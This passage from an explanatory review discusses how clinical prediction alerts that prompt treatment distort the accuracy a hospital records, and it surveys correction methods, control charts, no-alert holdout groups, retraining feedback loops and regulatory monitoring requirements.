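The source of the treatment effect estimate matters more than the formulas. In the earlier case, nurses pick out the sicker patients, so the 150 treated include 70 of the 80 who would deteriorate without treatment. Treatment halves their risk, leaving 35 events among the treated (23%) and 10 among the 50 untreated (20%). An analyst who compares these rates directly concludes that treatment raises risk by 3.3 points and gets a corrected PPV of 20%, when the true value is 40%. Dropping the treated patients gives the same wrong answer. The method improves on weighting only if it uses a better estimate of the treatment effect, such as one from a randomised trial.

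Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, whose attention to the alerts varied between runs. In one scenario the treatment was new, in another the model promoted an existing treatment, and in a third it also led clinicians to withhold treatment from some patients. In the fourth, something other than the model, such as a new laboratory test, increased treatment at the same time. When the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points, recorded sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and recorded PPV about 65% below. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios.

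However, under the published settings, the simulated clinicians' treatment decisions never depended on signs of a patient's risk that only they could see. The simulations therefore confirm the algebra but do not test the method against unmeasured confounding, which Ansari and colleagues call its main weakness.

The method also assumes that the model changes care only through its alerts. Suppose that, because no alert appears, staff don't treat some patients they would have treated before the launch, and 10 more patients deteriorate as a result. The model's net effect is then −2 points instead of −3, and because the formula attributes the whole effect to flagged patients, it gives a PPV of 35%. The method also does not yet apply to models that score a patient repeatedly, which excludes most hospital alerts, including Epic's. Like a silent period, it measures accuracy under the care that patients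 received before the launch.

### Control charts that sound an alarm

A hospital cannot tell from last month's corrected PPV whether a small drop is a real decline or chance. Factories use control charts for this, adding up small deviations until the total is too large to be likely by chance. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) adapts these charts to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days of discharge. In the case study, a clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days.

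Suppose a hospital wants an alarm if the PPV of its deterioration alert falls below 38%. Each flagged patient without an event adds 0.38 to a running total, and each one with an event subtracts 0.62. While the true PPV is 40%, the total falls by an average of 0.02 per flagged patient. If the PPV drops to 30%, the total rises by an average of 0.08 per flagged patient. The alarm goes off when the total rises by more than a set limit from any earlier point. Feng and colleagues set the limit so that a sound model would have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

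With live records, the chart becomes misleading as soon as the alert starts preventing events. The recorded PPV in the example is 25%, so the total rises by an average of 0.13 per flagged patient even though the model's accuracy has not changed. Weighting corrects this. A flagged patient has a 25% chance of going untreated, so each untreated patient with an event counts as four events and lowers the total by 3.62, while every other flagged patient raises it by 0.38. The average change per flagged patient is again −0.02. But some of the changes are now much larger, so the chart needs more patients to distinguish a real decline from chance.

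Feng and colleagues compared three things a chart could track: the average positive and negative predictive values, the same measures within chosen subgroups, and whether predicted risks are too extreme for any subgroup. They tested each with ordinary records and with records from patients randomised to follow-up or no follow-up. They simulated 12 ways the model could go wrong after 500 patients.

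The uncorrected chart was the fastest to detect a decline when risk changed for all patients, because the recorded PPV had already dropped at launch, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the corrected charts, those that tracked overly extreme predictions were consistently the best at detecting a decline. They do not need weights, because they compare each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment that patient received. Randomising patients sped up detection only when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, who were the smaller group under ordinary care.

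The researchers conclude that tracking extreme predictions in ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. The method still requires that no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome. It also requires a model that predicts risk both with and without treatment, which most alert systems do not. An alarm may also mean the model was badly calibrated for some small group from the start. Unlike the Michigan formulas, the chart does not show how far accuracy has fallen.

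A simpler chart follows only untreated patients. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) examine this option and propose a chart for calibration. According to Ansari and colleagues, simulations suggest that this chart becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more. This is a serious drawback because recorded accuracy is most misleading when clinicians trust the model.

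### A permanent group without alerts, or a pause

A hospital can avoid assumptions about treatment by continuing to withhold the model's output from a small random group of patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies this design mainly as a source of retraining data that the model's output has not influenced. Its example is a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, so that doctors can prescribe aspirin to those at high risk. Women without scores would receive the usual care, and researchers would fit the next version of the score to these women's outcomes. Patients who had a score but went untreated cannot replace this group, because doctors may have had reasons for not treating them.

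Patients in the group without scores lose the benefit of the score, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that every alternative also harms patients. If nobody updates the score, or researchers update it on distorted records, everyone gets inaccurate predictions, whereas withholding scores from one group confines the harm to that group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm at the best group size grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the population. At that rate, a population eight times larger has four times the total harm and half the harm per patient. By contrast, if the scores have a lasting error, each additional patient adds the same amount of harm. The argument is therefore strongest for a score used across a country and weakest for a model trained at one small hospital.

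How soon monitoring can detect a fall in PPV depends on the number of flagged patients without alerts. Suppose the hospital in the example has 1,000 patients a month and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%. It needs about 180 flagged patients without alerts, which requires a no-alert group of about 900 patients in all. Reaching that number would take 18 months if 5% of patients were assigned to the group, and four and a half months if 20% were. Since the alerts prevent 30 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, about 27 extra deteriorations would occur in either case before the hospital had its answer. A larger group therefore provides the evidence sooner with the same number of extra deteriorations, as long as the hospital shrinks it afterwards.

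Pausing the alerts for everyone is the extreme version of this approach. A pause of about 27 days would yield the same 180 flagged patients and the same 27 additional deteriorations. But all the patients would come from one month, so the effects of a flu outbreak could be mistaken for a change in the model, and there would be no patients with alerts during the same period for comparison. Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts, as they did at Penda Health, or come to rely on them so much that care during the pause is worse than it was before the launch. Withholding alerts from a random group instead would spread the patients over a longer period and allow a comparison with patients who have alerts at the same time, but learning from the alerts or reliance on them could still affect the results.

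Hospitals sometimes switch models off. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) report in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* that one sepsis model was taken out of service because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed patient data so much. They also accept that hospitals which cannot record whether doctors act on predictions would have to stop using their models until they can. The purpose of that pause would be to fix the records, not to test the model.

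### Testing whether predictions change outcomes at all

This correction is unnecessary if nobody acts on the predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test, called OP-AB, of whether anyone does. Researchers assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, record the outcomes and use a standard statistical test to compare the two groups. The assignment must be random because a real model gives different predictions to different kinds of patient, whose outcomes would differ even if nobody saw the predictions. Researchers can run the test before building a model.

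If α₀ and α₁ are the event rates in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each is

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

In the example, flagged patients have an event rate of 40% without an alert and 25% with one, so N is about 75. A hospital needs more patients than this, because with N patients the expected result only just reaches significance, and the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 150 patients per group. The number grows rapidly as the effect shrinks. If the alert lowered the rate only from 40% to 37%, N would be about 2,000.

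Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset designed to study the question, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect among men was so small that even tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. Position on a web page is also a poor substitute for a medical prediction.

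Applied literally in a hospital, the test would require randomly raising false alarms and suppressing real ones. Hiding some alerts only among patients the model flags is more defensible, but this is the same as keeping a group without alerts, which also shows how accurate the model is. The test can also miss effects that cancel out. If alerts help half the patients and harm the other half equally, the event rate is the same with and without alerts. A significant result therefore shows that predictions change outcomes, but a negative result does not rule this out.

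### Retraining on records that the model has changed

When monitoring suggests a decline in accuracy, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent records. In the original example, this lowers the flagged patients' scores to 25% and stops the alerts. These patients then go untreated, so if the hospital retrains again on the new records, their scores return to 40% and the alerts resume. Each further retraining switches the alerts off or on again, although the patients have not changed.

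Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that repeated retraining can settle into such an oscillation between two values, or converge on a score that correctly predicts the outcome of acting on it. Their result assumes that every new model fits its data perfectly, so a better statistical fit would not prevent the oscillation. The scores oscillate if the response to a small rise in the score lowers the event rate by at least as much as the score rose.

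Retraining can also do harm when the scores converge. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose many such patients share a score, and staff treat 83% of them when the score is 50% and proportionally fewer when it is lower. At launch the event rate falls to 17%. A model retrained on those records gives a score of 17%, so staff treat only 28% of patients and the rate rises to 39%. The next scores are 39%, 24% and 34%, and they settle at 30%. The model is then perfectly accurate, but staff treat only half the patients and 30% have the event, compared with 17% at launch.

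Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting models can produce worse results after an update, which could lead a hospital to reject a real improvement. The usual reason for retraining is that the underlying risks have drifted, but past records alone are often not enough to confirm this. Retraining on ordinary records is safe if nobody acts on the scores. Liley and colleagues give the example of doctors using EuroSCORE II, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, only to inform patients.

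Mistaken predictions can also feed back into a model's training data. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 healthy patients, and doctors accept 20 of these flags and record the condition. The next model learns from these 20 records as though they were correct and flags more patients like them. Adam, Chang and colleagues studied such feedback loops in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). According to Gower-Winter and Krempl's summary, relying too heavily on the predictions raised the share of healthy patients whom the retrained model wrongly flagged. Adam, Chang and colleagues later warned, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it.

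Vaid and colleagues considered earlier simulations of feedback unrealistic because those simulations assumed that doctors followed wrong predictions rigidly and neglected patients to an implausible degree. They used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive care records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. To imitate the model's use, they changed a chosen share of correctly predicted deaths in the next period to survivals, then retrained the model and repeated the process. With only 5% of those deaths prevented, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold that caught 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%. Most of the decline came in the first two or three rounds.

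The effect is surprisingly large for so few changed records, and prevention is probably not its only cause. The simulation also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of their low scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. Preventing 5% of the 90 deaths that the model correctly predicts removes about 4 or 5 deaths, while neglect at the starting specificity adds about 4 among low-scoring patients. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of prevention on retraining, because it combines prevention with neglect.

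Using one model can also make models for other outcomes less accurate. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues built a model to predict death after doctors had used a model for kidney injury. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. If doctors prevented half of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted, 185 of the deaths disappeared from the records. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%. Using another model can therefore alter a hospital's records even if the hospital has never used a model for deaths.

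Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs. One added an input showing whether doctors had acted on an earlier prediction, and the other removed the patients for whom they had. After retraining, these mostly restored the precision-recall results but not the specificity. In the kidney experiment, the repairs made no noticeable difference when doctors acted on many predictions. Removing patients also discards a large share of the serious cases. Both repairs require a record of which predictions doctors acted on, and Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to start keeping one immediately.

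Never retraining a model is also unsafe, because patients and treatments change. Balcarcel and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was still little evidence or guidance on how to update models in use. Retraining on patients without alerts remains the simplest solution, but a hospital with no such group can use the Michigan correction to check whether its model needs retraining.

### Whether to track accuracy or patients' outcomes

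Some researchers think accuracy is the wrong thing to monitor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, whose radiotherapy example showed a harmful model gaining accuracy, argue that a drop in AUROC after launch is sometimes desirable, and that withdrawing a model because of it could hurt patients. The medical informatics article *AI as an intervention* makes a similar argument about model development. It starts with the outcome a hospital wants to improve, and judges a model by whether it changes what clinicians do and whether that change helps.

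Ansari and colleagues object that we cannot tell from outcomes alone what went wrong. Outcomes may fail to improve because of the staff or the treatment, and they may improve because of the season or some other change in care. The table uses the original example, in which 100 of every 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, to illustrate the problem. Each fault halves the number of deteriorations that the alerts prevent.

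| What changed | Deteriorations per 1,000 | Flagged patients treated | Recorded PPV | Corrected PPV, correct treatment effect | Corrected PPV, old treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 150 | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| The model flags 40 of the 100, not 80 | 85 | 150 | 12.5% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Staff treat half as many flagged patients | 85 | 75 | 32.5% | 40% | 40% |
| The treatment is half as effective | 85 | 150 | 32.5% | 40% | 47.5% |

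A hospital that tracked only deteriorations would see the same rise from 70 to 85 in every case. If it tracked only recorded PPV, it would see an improvement when its staff lost interest or its treatment became less effective. It could detect the faulty model from the corrected PPV and the staff problem from the number of patients treated.

The last column shows a weakness in the correction. Ansari and colleagues suggest that a hospital may need to estimate the treatment's effect only once, because it often stays constant. But if treatment halves each patient's risk, it lowers risk by fewer percentage points when the model starts to flag healthier patients. A hospital using the old estimate would calculate that the PPV had fallen to 27.5% when it had really fallen to 20%. If the treatment became less effective, the hospital would think that the model had improved. Re-estimating the effect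 for the patients currently receiving treatment avoids both errors, but it requires recent data without unmeasured confounding.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tracking outcomes can show whether to keep the alerts, but only with a comparison group that shows what would have happened without them. Tracking corrected accuracy and treatment helps identify what to fix, which is why Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians follow it consistently and the model appears to be getting less accurate, the advice may be working. The decline may also be real, as the table's second row shows, so telling the two apart also requires an estimate of the treatment effect.

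### What regulators ask for

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that medical companies and hospitals could do this by tracking error rates, calibration, changes in the input data, false positives and false negatives, harm to patients and how often physicians override the system. These are all worth recording, and the overrides would help to separate the model's errors from the staff's response. But unless the hospital corrects for treatment, its count of false positives will include patients who avoided the predicted outcome because the alert led staff to treat them.

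Liley and colleagues and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote when the EU treated each updated score as a new product that needed its own approval, and the FDA had proposed letting developers update models under a monitoring plan. Liley and colleagues called the FDA's approach potentially seriously flawed, because a developer could retrain a model on distorted data without anyone noticing. The FDA has since issued guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes intended changes in advance.

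*SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, cites that guidance and gives an example of a monitoring plan in which the hospital reviews calibration and subgroup AUROC every quarter. The hospital must revalidate the model if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the event rate shifts by more than 10%. An effective alert could trip both rules. In the original example, the event rate falls from 10% to 7%, a relative change of 30%. If staff treated all 200 flagged patients and the treatment prevented 60% of their deteriorations, the AUROC would drop from 0.83 to just under 0.72 with no change in the model. Revalidating on patients without alerts would do no harm, but repeating the test on live records would only reproduce the false alarm.

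The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, has proposed that regulators require periodic revalidation at lengthening intervals for devices with stable output, and continuous performance monitoring for AI whose output is unpredictable by design. Reporting standards have the same gap as the monitoring plans. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, the main guideline for publishing studies of prediction models, does not require authors to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance.
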